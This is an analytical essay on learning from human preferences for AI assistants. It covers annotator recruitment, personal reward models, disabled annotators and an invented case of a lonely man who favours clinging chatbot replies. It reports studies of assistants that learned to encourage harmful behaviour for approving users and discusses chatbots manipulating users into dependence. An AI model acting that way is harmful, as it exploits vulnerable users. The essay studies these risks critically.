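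Learning from a user's choices avoids the label but can still lead to stereotyping. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes an earlier method, SynthesizeMe, in which a language model proposes explanations for a user's choices and writes a description of the person. Someone who picks the cheaper of two holiday plans might then receive advice meant for poor people in unrelated conversations. The developer could at least show the user a written description and let them correct it, whereas a list of numbers such as *z* would mean nothing to most people.

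Flattery is harder to deal with, because it can get worse as personalisation gets more accurate. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on approval from simulated users, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% who rewarded it for doing so. A personal reward model could also favour harmful replies only for the users who approve of them. If an isolated user consistently prefers replies that discourage contact with friends, a reward model that predicts this user's choices perfectly will score those replies highest. A pooled model might score them lower, because most people would reject them.

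*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* lists psychological manipulation among the dangers and proposes bounded personalisation, which adapts answers to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. This is a reasonable way to accommodate a taste for short answers while refusing a wish for encouragement to stop eating. But a universal limit can be wrong for atypical users. For example, a ban on detailed drug advice can stop someone who already uses drugs from learning how to avoid an overdose. Developers would therefore have to set the limits using evidence about what happens to such users, not just which answers they prefer.

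## Collecting feedback from people the data represents badly

Distributional and personal reward models change how a developer uses people's choices, but they cannot supply information the choices lack. Suppose no answer in the college admissions data mentions the Pell Grant. Then no choice between answers can show that a student needs to know about it, so no method can learn that need from the comparisons. A reward model might still score an answer about the grant highly, but only because of its base model's training or the answer's resemblance to other answers.

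The developer therefore has to change the data, for example by choosing who judges which prompts. In the earlier example of 100,000 randomly assigned comparisons, people with a rare need judged a relevant prompt only ten times. Suppose the developer replaces those ten comparisons with 1,000 new ones from the same group, who always choose the answer that meets the need. That answer's share of the comparisons on relevant prompts rises from about 40% to 70%. This gives 1% of annotators half of the influence on those prompts, so the developer is also deciding how much weight they should have. The method works only if the developer can find these people and offer them an answer that meets the need.

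### Giving people answers that differ

Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses the problem of answers that are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want religious comfort and others a secular reply, but nobody can choose religious comfort if the language model writing the answers never offers it.

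The researchers first surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose among answers that differed by design along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values (which emphasise economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

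Developers usually generate the answers for a comparison independently of one another. On average, 15% of sets of four made this way contained an answer that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. This method is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one answer makes a similar one less likely.

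To see whether this affected training, they took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best fitted a chosen value. They trained Llama models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the originals'. These are the win rates for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, after training on the chosen answers and then with DPO, where 50% means no change:

| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
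|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Varied answers from one model did better than independent answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 tests, which covered two models, four values and four methods. The exception was the test that used examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values.

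The experiment shows that training can miss a common preference if the answers barely differ. It did not use the human choices in Community Alignment, and it does not show that people who hold these values would prefer the trained models. Asking for diverse values may also fail to produce an answer that meets a rare medical need. A smaller study before the survey partly addressed this problem by letting participants describe an answer that would suit them if none of those offered did.

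### Whom Community Alignment reached

The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The researchers wanted annotators in each country to match the people who use generative AI there by age, gender and education. For ethnicity they relied on census figures or the best substitute. They missed several of these targets:

| Country | Annotators | Aged 55 or over | No education beyond secondary school |
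|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| France | 505 | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Italy | 531 | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| Brazil | 703 | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| India | 1,192 | 4.2% | 14.9% |

Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call, and many finished late or not at all. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company managing the work had to check annotators' written explanations. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less education outside the United States. Not everyone who was invited completed the work, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men.

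The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for under-represented groups, then selected 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets. They could not balance education as well, and they warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

The researchers' choice of prompts also made health needs less likely to appear. Annotators judged answers to their own prompts and to a preset list of 1,146, which a language model had written under instructions to avoid physical, mental and emotional health. Annotators could raise these subjects themselves, but different people rarely write the same prompt. The data are therefore weakest on health in the sets of answers that at least ten people judged, which would otherwise be the most useful for studying disagreement.

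For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. These explanations can reveal a need that the choice alone would hide. For example, two students might reject the same answer about college, one because it is too long and the other because it does not mention how to pay for college.

### Using human labels where simulated ones fail

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may ask a language model to predict what a person with a given profile would choose. These simulated labels are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which simulated labels to replace with human ones.

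They first measure how well the labels represent each person. If person *i* has *M* comparisons and *S* is the set of comparisons for which the developer buys human labels, the quality of that person's labels is

$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:\,(i,j) \notin S} \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\right]$$

Here *p̂* is the simulated probability that the person chooses the first answer, and *Y* is 1 if they actually choose it and 0 if they don't. Human labels count as having no error. WAPA looks for the set *S*, within a fixed budget, that maximises

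$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i(S) + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where *ε* is a fixed number, 0.5 in the experiments, and a logarithm replaces the fraction when *ρ* is 0.

The developer sets two priorities. The first, *γ*, controls the weights *w* by giving members of a group the developer considers especially important *γ* times the weight of everyone else. The second, *ρ*, controls how much extra priority people get when their labels are currently poor. At *ρ* = 1, equal improvements count the same for people with the same weight. At *ρ* = −5, a small improvement for a person with a quality of 0.77 counts about 1.25 times as much as the same improvement for a person at 0.82. In one of the datasets, those were roughly the starting levels of the worst-represented tenth of people and of the average person.

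WAPA has to estimate the errors before it has any human labels, so it compares the simulator, a small model, with the average prediction of three larger models. If the simulator gives the first answer a 90% chance and the larger models' average is 20%, the estimated error is 0.65, so a human label looks valuable. If the average is also 90%, the estimated error is 0.09. The algorithm repeatedly selects the label with the largest estimated benefit, and Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises the estimated objective.

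WAPA's reliance on other models is a weakness when users are atypical. Suppose a low-income student would choose the answer with the Pell Grant information, but every model gives the other answer a 90% chance. The true error is 0.81, but WAPA estimates it at 0.09 and will probably use the budget elsewhere. The method is good at finding people whose choices the larger models predict well and the small model predicts badly, but it can easily miss people whose choices all the models predict badly.

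With *γ* = 2 and *ρ* = −5, assistants trained only on true labels predicted people's choices better on average than assistants trained only on simulated ones. Using human labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of that gap, and the best competing method closed 50% to 59%. In absolute terms, WAPA's lead was only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points, so the whole gap was probably between one and three points.

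These training experiments used personas with synthetic preferences instead of real people. The researchers simulated collecting human labels offline by revealing labels already in the dataset. The priority group was a random 10% of personas and did not represent vulnerable users.

The two settings clearly changed who got better labels. With *ρ* at 1, doubling *γ* raised the quality of the priority group's labels by 9 to 10 points and directed more than a third of the budget to that group, leaving less for poorly represented people outside it. Lowering *ρ* to −5 reversed part of this shift. But assistants trained on labels from four combinations of settings differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure. Choosing informative comparisons therefore mattered more to the finished assistants than choosing whom to prioritise. WAPA also measures welfare only by label accuracy, so a person whose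 harmful choices are easy to predict counts as well served.

Real people's reactions to AI-written annotations are a different kind of evidence about simulated annotators. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language with those of trained members of the disability community in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. Disabled participants agreed equally with both but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and accessible. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations, which a developer who looked only at agreement would miss. The task was to explain offensive wording, so the result does not show that a model can predict what help a disabled person needs.

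### Asking annotators where they judge from

Profiles in datasets such as PRISM record fixed traits, but which part of a person's life matters can change from one judgment to the next. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested what they call reflexive annotating, in which annotators consider how their background and experiences affect each judgment. They recruited 30 crowdworkers, nine of them disabled, and later interviewed five.

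The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They highlighted the passages that influenced them, tagged each one with the relevant parts of their identity and explained the connection. One woman tagged her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the skincare advertisement. A fixed profile would have included her gender and ethnicity without showing which one mattered to each judgment.

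The exercise also made some workers reconsider. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that the requirement for native English could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Another admitted she had no first-hand understanding of disability and said, "I tend to overlook those needs." A developer could use such admissions to decide which judgments to check with someone else.

The tags were less reliable than the explanations. One worker wrote that the skincare advertisement could make people with low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage only with her gender. A reward model that received the tag without her explanation would link her rating to gender instead of income. Arzberger and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their workers rated the fairness of texts instead of comparing an assistant's answers. Their method could still give a reward model some hidden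 context as an input, if the assistant can later find out whether the same context applies to its user.

### Disabled people as judges of harm

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project to test language models for harms to disabled users, gave disabled people more control. More than 100 disabled people helped identify types of harm in five online workshops. Disabled contributors could then veto any category that did not seem meaningful to the people it was supposed to protect. The harms they identified included pity, advice to hide a disability, and answers that get worse once a user mentions having one.

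The resulting test has 175 prompts. Many are ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. An answer to that question would be dangerous if it suggested touching a hot pan. Four annotators, whose experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, judged 525 answers from three models. Two annotators judged each answer, and they disagreed on 143 answers (27%). Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and barely better than chance on pity. When the annotators separately rated the prompts, each gave the highest ratings to categories of harm close to their own disability.

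Recruiting "a disabled annotator" is therefore not enough to represent disabled people. The test also covers hearing and speech, neither of which appears in the description of the annotators' experience. A fifth person, chosen for expertise in testing AI systems for failures, settled the disputes over 143 answers, judging 86 of them safe. This gave each answer a single label, but it also let one person overrule an annotator with lived experience each time.

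DisaBench is a test, so it does not show what would happen if a developer trained a reward model on such judgments. Its workshops could still help with training data, because they revealed types of harm that a developer might not have known to ask about. Kim and colleagues recruited the workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which probably left out many people who cannot work.

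### Burden, pay, consent and privacy

The people with the most useful experience may find it hardest to describe. Some of Arzberger and colleagues' workers had to revisit painful memories, and others gave very short or unrelated answers, which the researchers interpret as a way of withdrawing from a demanding task. Community Alignment's managers removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor explanations, and a quality check like that could mistake withdrawal for careless work. Letting people skip a question without losing pay would separate the two and make consent more meaningful.

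Kim and colleagues limited annotation sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators pass distressing categories to someone else. This protects annotators, but the people most affected by a subject may then be the least likely to judge it.

Pay varied widely between the projects. Arzberger and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 32 minutes on average, or about £4.80 per person. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A person's education has little to do with how much they can reveal about their own needs, though it may be a sensible basis for pay when the work requires expertise. Paying by the hour at least compensates people who read slowly for their extra time, which a flat fee does not.

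Detailed records also make people easier to identify. Of the 505 French annotators in Community Alignment, about 8% were 55 or over, 21% were immigrants and 40% were women. If these traits are independent, only about three annotators were immigrant women aged 55 or over. Also recording a rare illness could identify one person even without a name. Arzberger and colleagues warn that combined details can reveal sensitive traits. One of their interviewees was uncomfortable sharing personal information until she was told the platform would not pass it on.

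For the same reason, Kim and colleagues plan to release DisaBench's prompts and answers but not its four annotators' judgments, so other researchers won't be able to study the disagreements or train on them. A developer could instead keep the judgments private and train on them internally. Before agreeing, participants would need to know about this use and that deleting a record later might not remove its influence from a trained model.

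### Speaking for someone who cannot take part

Some people are missing from the data because the task excludes them. Annotators over 55 could take part in Community Alignment with help on a video call. Two people who answered Arzberger and colleagues in Spanish might have stayed in the study if a translator had been available. Removing such obstacles is better than asking someone else to guess what these people want.

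A young child, a person with advanced dementia or someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to give feedback, or unable to do so safely. The developer then needs a proxy, and each kind has limitations. Clinicians may never have relied on a chatbot themselves. Carers know the person's daily life but may prefer answers that make caring easier. People who have recovered from a crisis can describe it from experience, but they may no longer want what they wanted then.

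The disagreements in DisaBench suggest that proxies are probably more reliable judges of physical danger than of dignity. Most people can recognise that touching a hot pan is dangerous, but even annotators with disabilities often disagreed about whether an answer was pitying.

A developer can partly test proxies, such as carers, by asking them to predict the choices of people in the group who can answer. Using more proxies helps if their mistakes are random, but if most of them make the same mistake, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Proxies who do well on this test may still misjudge the needs of those who cannot answer, because people with advanced dementia may need different things from people with mild dementia. The developer should at least record which labels came from proxies, so that the person's own judgment can replace them if it becomes available.

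## Arguments over what preferences can say about needs

With better data and more detailed reward models, a developer can learn what people prefer, but writers on AI disagree about whether the developer should act on those preferences. Some defend a single shared reward, while others want fair and open rules for combining preferences. A third group doubts that preferences are good evidence of needs, and a fourth argues that developers must look for needs that dependent users have never stated.

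An invented case shows where these views differ. A retired man lives alone and talks to a chatbot every evening. Whenever he compares replies, he picks the one in which the chatbot says it missed him, urges him to come back soon or claims to understand him better than his daughter does. Most users find such replies cloying. He is a competent adult, and he says these conversations are the best part of his day.

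### The case for one shared reward

A shared reward sets the same limits for everyone. Most people dislike clinging replies, so these score low and the assistant rarely produces them. This protects the man without anyone having to find out that he is lonely, which a reward fitted to his own choices would not do.

A shared reward also limits how much people can gain by wanting something intensely, which addresses the warning from Siththaranjan and colleagues about serving the most extreme preferences. A single reward model is easier to inspect, too, because an auditor can run 1,000 difficult answers through it and check the scores. If each of a million users had a separate reward model, the same test would produce a billion scores, and the auditor could check only a small sample.

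The main objection is that shared limits are still somebody's value judgment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about safety rules, which contain values that people easily forget. The man's protection is also accidental, because the majority marks down clinging replies for being annoying, without considering what they might do to him. If most users enjoyed such replies, the same reward would favour them. Inspection has a similar weakness, because an auditor who doesn't think to test for financial aid advice will not notice that it is missing.

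Uniform limits can also drive people elsewhere. Xu and colleagues argue that users who cannot get affection from a well-governed chatbot will turn to openly available models or role-play communities, where the risk is greater and harder to see. They do not measure how many people would do this.

### Aggregation as a political choice

People who want preferences represented fairly point out that every way of combining them benefits some users at the expense of others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares the assistant that RLHF produces with the one that would maximise a weighted average of users' utilities. Some users would be better off with the second assistant, while others are better off with the RLHF one. On this view, choosing how to combine preferences is a political decision, so the people it affects should have a say.

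Fair representation also requires questions that let people express what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that many preferences come with conditions, such as wanting a behaviour only on request or only if it suits the user's age. People can't express these conditions by choosing between two answers. The paper also found that people disagree about whether AI should simulate a human, and warned that a "tyranny of averages" might drown out those who dislike it.

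A conditional rule could settle the lonely man's case. The assistant might avoid affectionate language by default and use it with adults who ask for it. He would get the language he wants, and other users would not have to put up with it.

But a fair procedure can still give a harmful result. If clinging replies make the man more isolated, representing his preference accurately will isolate him further, and recruiting more lonely people might strengthen the vote for such replies. Fair rules can also fail someone who loses repeatedly. A patient who is outvoted on medical advice gains little from being in the majority on how replies are formatted, which weakens one defence of majority rule, that people who lose one vote can win others.

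### An error, a clue or a vote

How a developer should treat a minority label depends on what the annotators are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the developer's own judgment to cases that the developer has no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** annotators help the developer find out about facts or about a community's opinions.
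- **Authority:** annotators decide on behalf of the public, somewhat like a small legislature.

Suppose that one annotator in ten prefers the clinging reply. The roles have different consequences for that label and for the rest of the process:

| Role of annotators | What the lone label is | Whom to recruit | Is agreement a good check? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | An error, if the developer disagrees | People who judge as the developer would | Yes | A majority is usually enough |
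| Evidence about facts | A possible clue | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Yes | A majority can be reasonable |
| Evidence about opinions | Part of the spread of opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A vote | A random, representative sample | No | By whatever rule is fair |

InstructGPT mostly followed the extension model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their judgments as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. This kept responsibility for the results with OpenAI, which Coyne considers an advantage of the extension model. But the model also leaves decisions to a few designers, which risks elitism and paternalism.

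The evidence model gives the best reason to listen to a small group. People in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, so the developer needs annotators with varied experience, even if the mix does not match the population. If nine annotators approve a medicine dose and a kidney patient objects, the developer should check the dose instead of counting votes.

Annotators have authority only if they are a representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Even then, a minority can be outvoted, so the say it gets under the authority model may not be enough to protect it.

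Many projects mix these roles in ways that defeat their purpose. A company might recruit disabled annotators for their experience and then remove those who disagree with the majority. Coyne argues that minorities disappear this way when a developer who should be measuring or representing public opinion treats dissent as noise. Instructions to pick the "helpful" answer make this worse because they don't specify whether annotators should follow company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. A company can also understate its responsibility by claiming that annotators made a decision when it controlled the outcome.

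Coyne therefore recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment. In the lonely man's case, the developer could choose the assistant's general tone, look for evidence on whether constant contact isolates people, and ask a representative panel whether chatbots may claim to miss anyone. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the results, and Coyne leaves open which of the three models to use for that decision.

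### Disagreement that does not come from values

Fair representation assumes that annotators' answers express their views. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how often each annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart to similar prompts. Annotators who did this more often gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation of −0.65).

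The paper's main text reports that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points lower than the more consistent half. The abstract instead describes a shift of about 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Removing the less consistent of two equal halves would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as differences in values. One annotator rated two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor, giving one 100 and the other 0. In PRISM, another annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

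These results are a warning for developers who treat all disagreement as a difference in values. A pluralistic reward model could find a group of annotators who seem relaxed about harm and learn a separate reward for them. If many of them answered inconsistently, the model would preserve measurement error as if it were a minority's values.

The correlation does not show that all low harm ratings are mistakes, because it leaves more than half of the variation in annotators' average ratings unexplained. The rating scale might also produce part of the correlation, since someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would raise the average harm rating in the data, which could hurt users who need frank advice about drugs. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether it would improve a reward model.

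The response to inconsistency should also depend on the annotators' role. Inconsistent judgments are weaker evidence, but voters do not normally lose their vote for changing their minds. The lonely man would pass a consistency check anyway, because he prefers the clinging reply every time.

### Why a stable preference can mislead

A preference can be stable because a person has stopped hoping for anything better. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people form it in response to having few options. The usual example is the fox in Aesop's fable, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The lonely man may prefer the chatbot to human company because he no longer expects to have any.

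Economists have made similar criticisms of treating choices as a measure of welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on work by Amartya Sen and Samuel Bowles to argue that choices also reflect adaptation, social institutions, identity and power. It adds that an AI system can shape the preferences it then satisfies, for example by learning which emotions keep people engaged or by making it painful to leave. Months of affectionate replies may have created the man's desire for constant contact. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that a developer who measures only satisfied preferences cannot tell whether a system respects people's wishes or has changed them.

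Preferences can also mislead when people lack information, like the student who has never heard of the Pell Grant, or when they choose something that harms them. Some Claude users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. They may have misjudged what they wanted, but Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a robust human desire to defer.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest criticism. It argues that a preference reveals too little about a person's reasons. The word can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgment that it is better overall. The lonely man's choice of reply might reflect any of these. He might enjoy being told that the chatbot missed him and still think, if someone asked, that seeing his daughter would be better for him.

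According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, rather than report what end users prefer. They would therefore train an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant that are negotiated by the people it affects. Such an assistant might comfort a lonely person without discouraging other relationships, regardless of what that person clicks on. They present this as a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

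A developer could dismiss any preference it dislikes as adaptive, but people often adapt for good reasons. Someone who becomes disabled may come to value a different kind of life, and an outsider who calls this resignation could be wrong and insulting. Taking the chatbot away from the lonely man would not give him friends, and he may have decided it was his best remaining option after trying clubs and neighbours and finding them disappointing.

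Showing that a preference is adaptive also does not establish what the person needs. The developer must still learn that from somewhere, and the man knows things about his life that nobody else does. Negotiated standards have a similar difficulty, since somebody must decide who takes part and what happens when they disagree.

### Duties that come from dependence

Writers on care ask what a developer owes people who rely on its product. Xu and colleagues argue that obligations arise when some people know they can harm others. The lonely man is unlikely to report a problem because, to him, becoming attached feels like things are going well. The assistant therefore has to look for signs of harm, such as distress when it is unavailable or fewer mentions of other people, rather than wait for a complaint.

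They recommend that the assistant respond early and gently. It would keep a calm tone, avoid endearments and never claim to be the only one who understands him. It would sometimes direct him towards other people and not make him feel guilty for leaving. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) applies a similar test to emotional support. It asks how a chatbot affects people's connections and patterns of dependency, as well as whether it makes them feel better.

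*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) compares developers to professionals who must act in their clients' interests, and argues that they owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of care includes a duty to investigate, and developers owe more care and candour when they offer a companion chatbot than when they offer a work assistant. A company that sells companionship would therefore have to find out what happens to its lonely users, even if none of them complain.

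Dependence is also a reason to make changes carefully. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, cite a study of Replika, a companion app whose developer changed the companions' personalities without users' agreement. The study found evidence that the changes measurably harmed users' mental health. Suddenly making the lonely man's chatbot cold could hurt him, even if the chatbot should never have encouraged his attachment.

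However, a company must monitor people closely to notice their unstated needs. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers users' motivations from their behaviour, and acknowledges that others could use this technology for surveillance or persuasion. In the lonely man's case, persuasion might mean keeping him talking.

It is also doubtful that a chatbot can care in the usual sense. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes care between people as concern for someone's wellbeing for its own sake, which goes beyond doing helpful things. A company can still have duties to users even if its chatbot feels nothing, but users may trust a chatbot that sounds caring more than they should. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems cannot reliably do what the researchers' own proposals require.

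### Comparing one person's gain with another's

These views differ most sharply on whether a developer can compare how much different people have at stake, as averaging utility requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a long-running dispute over what utility means. On one interpretation, it measures welfare and can be compared between people. On the other, it only represents how each person ranks their options, so adding up different people's utilities makes no sense.

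Suppose that a developer must choose one style for everyone, and that 5% of users are lonely people who want constant contact. The following invented figures show the effect of choosing the clinging style over an ordinary one:

| What the developer measures | Each lonely user | Each other user | Average | Style chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | +30 | −1 | +0.55 | Clinging |
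| Preferences, with everyone's stake set to 1 | +1 | −1 | −0.90 | Ordinary |
| Wellbeing after a year | −10 | −1 | −1.45 | Ordinary |

Counting the strength of preferences gives every user a clinging assistant because a few people want it badly. Setting everyone's stake to 1 prevents this, but it would also discount the greater need of the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Their gain would count as 1 instead of 20, the average effect would fall from +3.2 to −0.6, and the developer would leave the information out.

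Measuring wellbeing distinguishes the two cases, because in this example college funding helps the student while constant contact harms the man. Some comparisons of wellbeing seem reasonable. Losing the chance to go to college is worse than reading an unnecessary paragraph, and few people would call the two incomparable. It is harder to compare the comfort of a nightly conversation with the value of a friendship that might never happen, and the man may not be able to rank these even for himself.

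### Who may override a preference

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of training an assistant from a written specification, used principles that firmly reject it. Under these principles, the assistant should explain risks that a person may not have considered and then respect the choice, because that person has to live with the consequences. The chatbot could therefore tell the lonely man once that heavy use might crowd out other relationships, and then leave the decision to him.

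Some care theorists would go further. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, cites the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often act against a person's immediate wishes to help them flourish. Rousse adds that ethical care must respect autonomy, remain accountable and avoid domination. He also uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. The man might want another hour with the chatbot but wish he wanted to call his daughter instead.

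The assistant could therefore offer, at a calm moment, to remind him to call her, and he could accept, refuse or change his mind later. Following a plan he chose himself is much easier to justify than following one a developer chose for him.

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating safety and autonomy as a choice between two options, which leaves out the responses in between. For the lonely man, these might range from mild to severe:

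1. The assistant stops claiming that it missed him.
2. It mentions other people and asks about them.
3. It explains the risk of relying on it too much.
4. It suggests a break after a long conversation.
5. It refuses to talk to him for more than an hour a day.

The first step hardly restricts him, since he can still talk every evening and the assistant only stops saying something it has no good basis for. His right to make decisions about his own life does not oblige a company to flatter or manipulate him on request. The last step overrides his choice, so it needs much stronger evidence of harm. The middle steps can become paternalistic if repeated, because even a kind suggestion becomes nagging when he hears it every evening.

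Xu and colleagues propose limits on such interventions. The assistant should infer no more than it needs, let its assessments expire and match its response to the severity of the risk. Users must also be able to dispute an assessment, and their objections must be able to change the outcome. This requirement conflicts with their warning that apparent consent does not prove autonomy. If the assistant treats the man's objection as another sign of dependence, he has no way to dispute the assessment successfully. Xu and colleagues partly resolve this by requiring the assistant to treat his account of his own life as evidence rather than as a symptom.

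Who decides also matters. A developer has a financial interest in how much the man talks, clinicians know more about isolation than about his life, and other users may simply find his taste embarrassing. All three have a better claim to set a general rule, such as barring chatbots from discouraging family contact, than to decide how he spends his evenings. The case for stepping in is stronger if he is planning suicide, or if the user is a child who has not yet learned what to expect from a relationship.

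A competent adult's claim to protection from a chatbot depends largely on facts that his choices between replies do not show. If he used to see his daughter every week and stopped after the chatbot criticised her, his claim is strong. If she lives abroad and he has been alone for years, the same replies may be doing him little harm.
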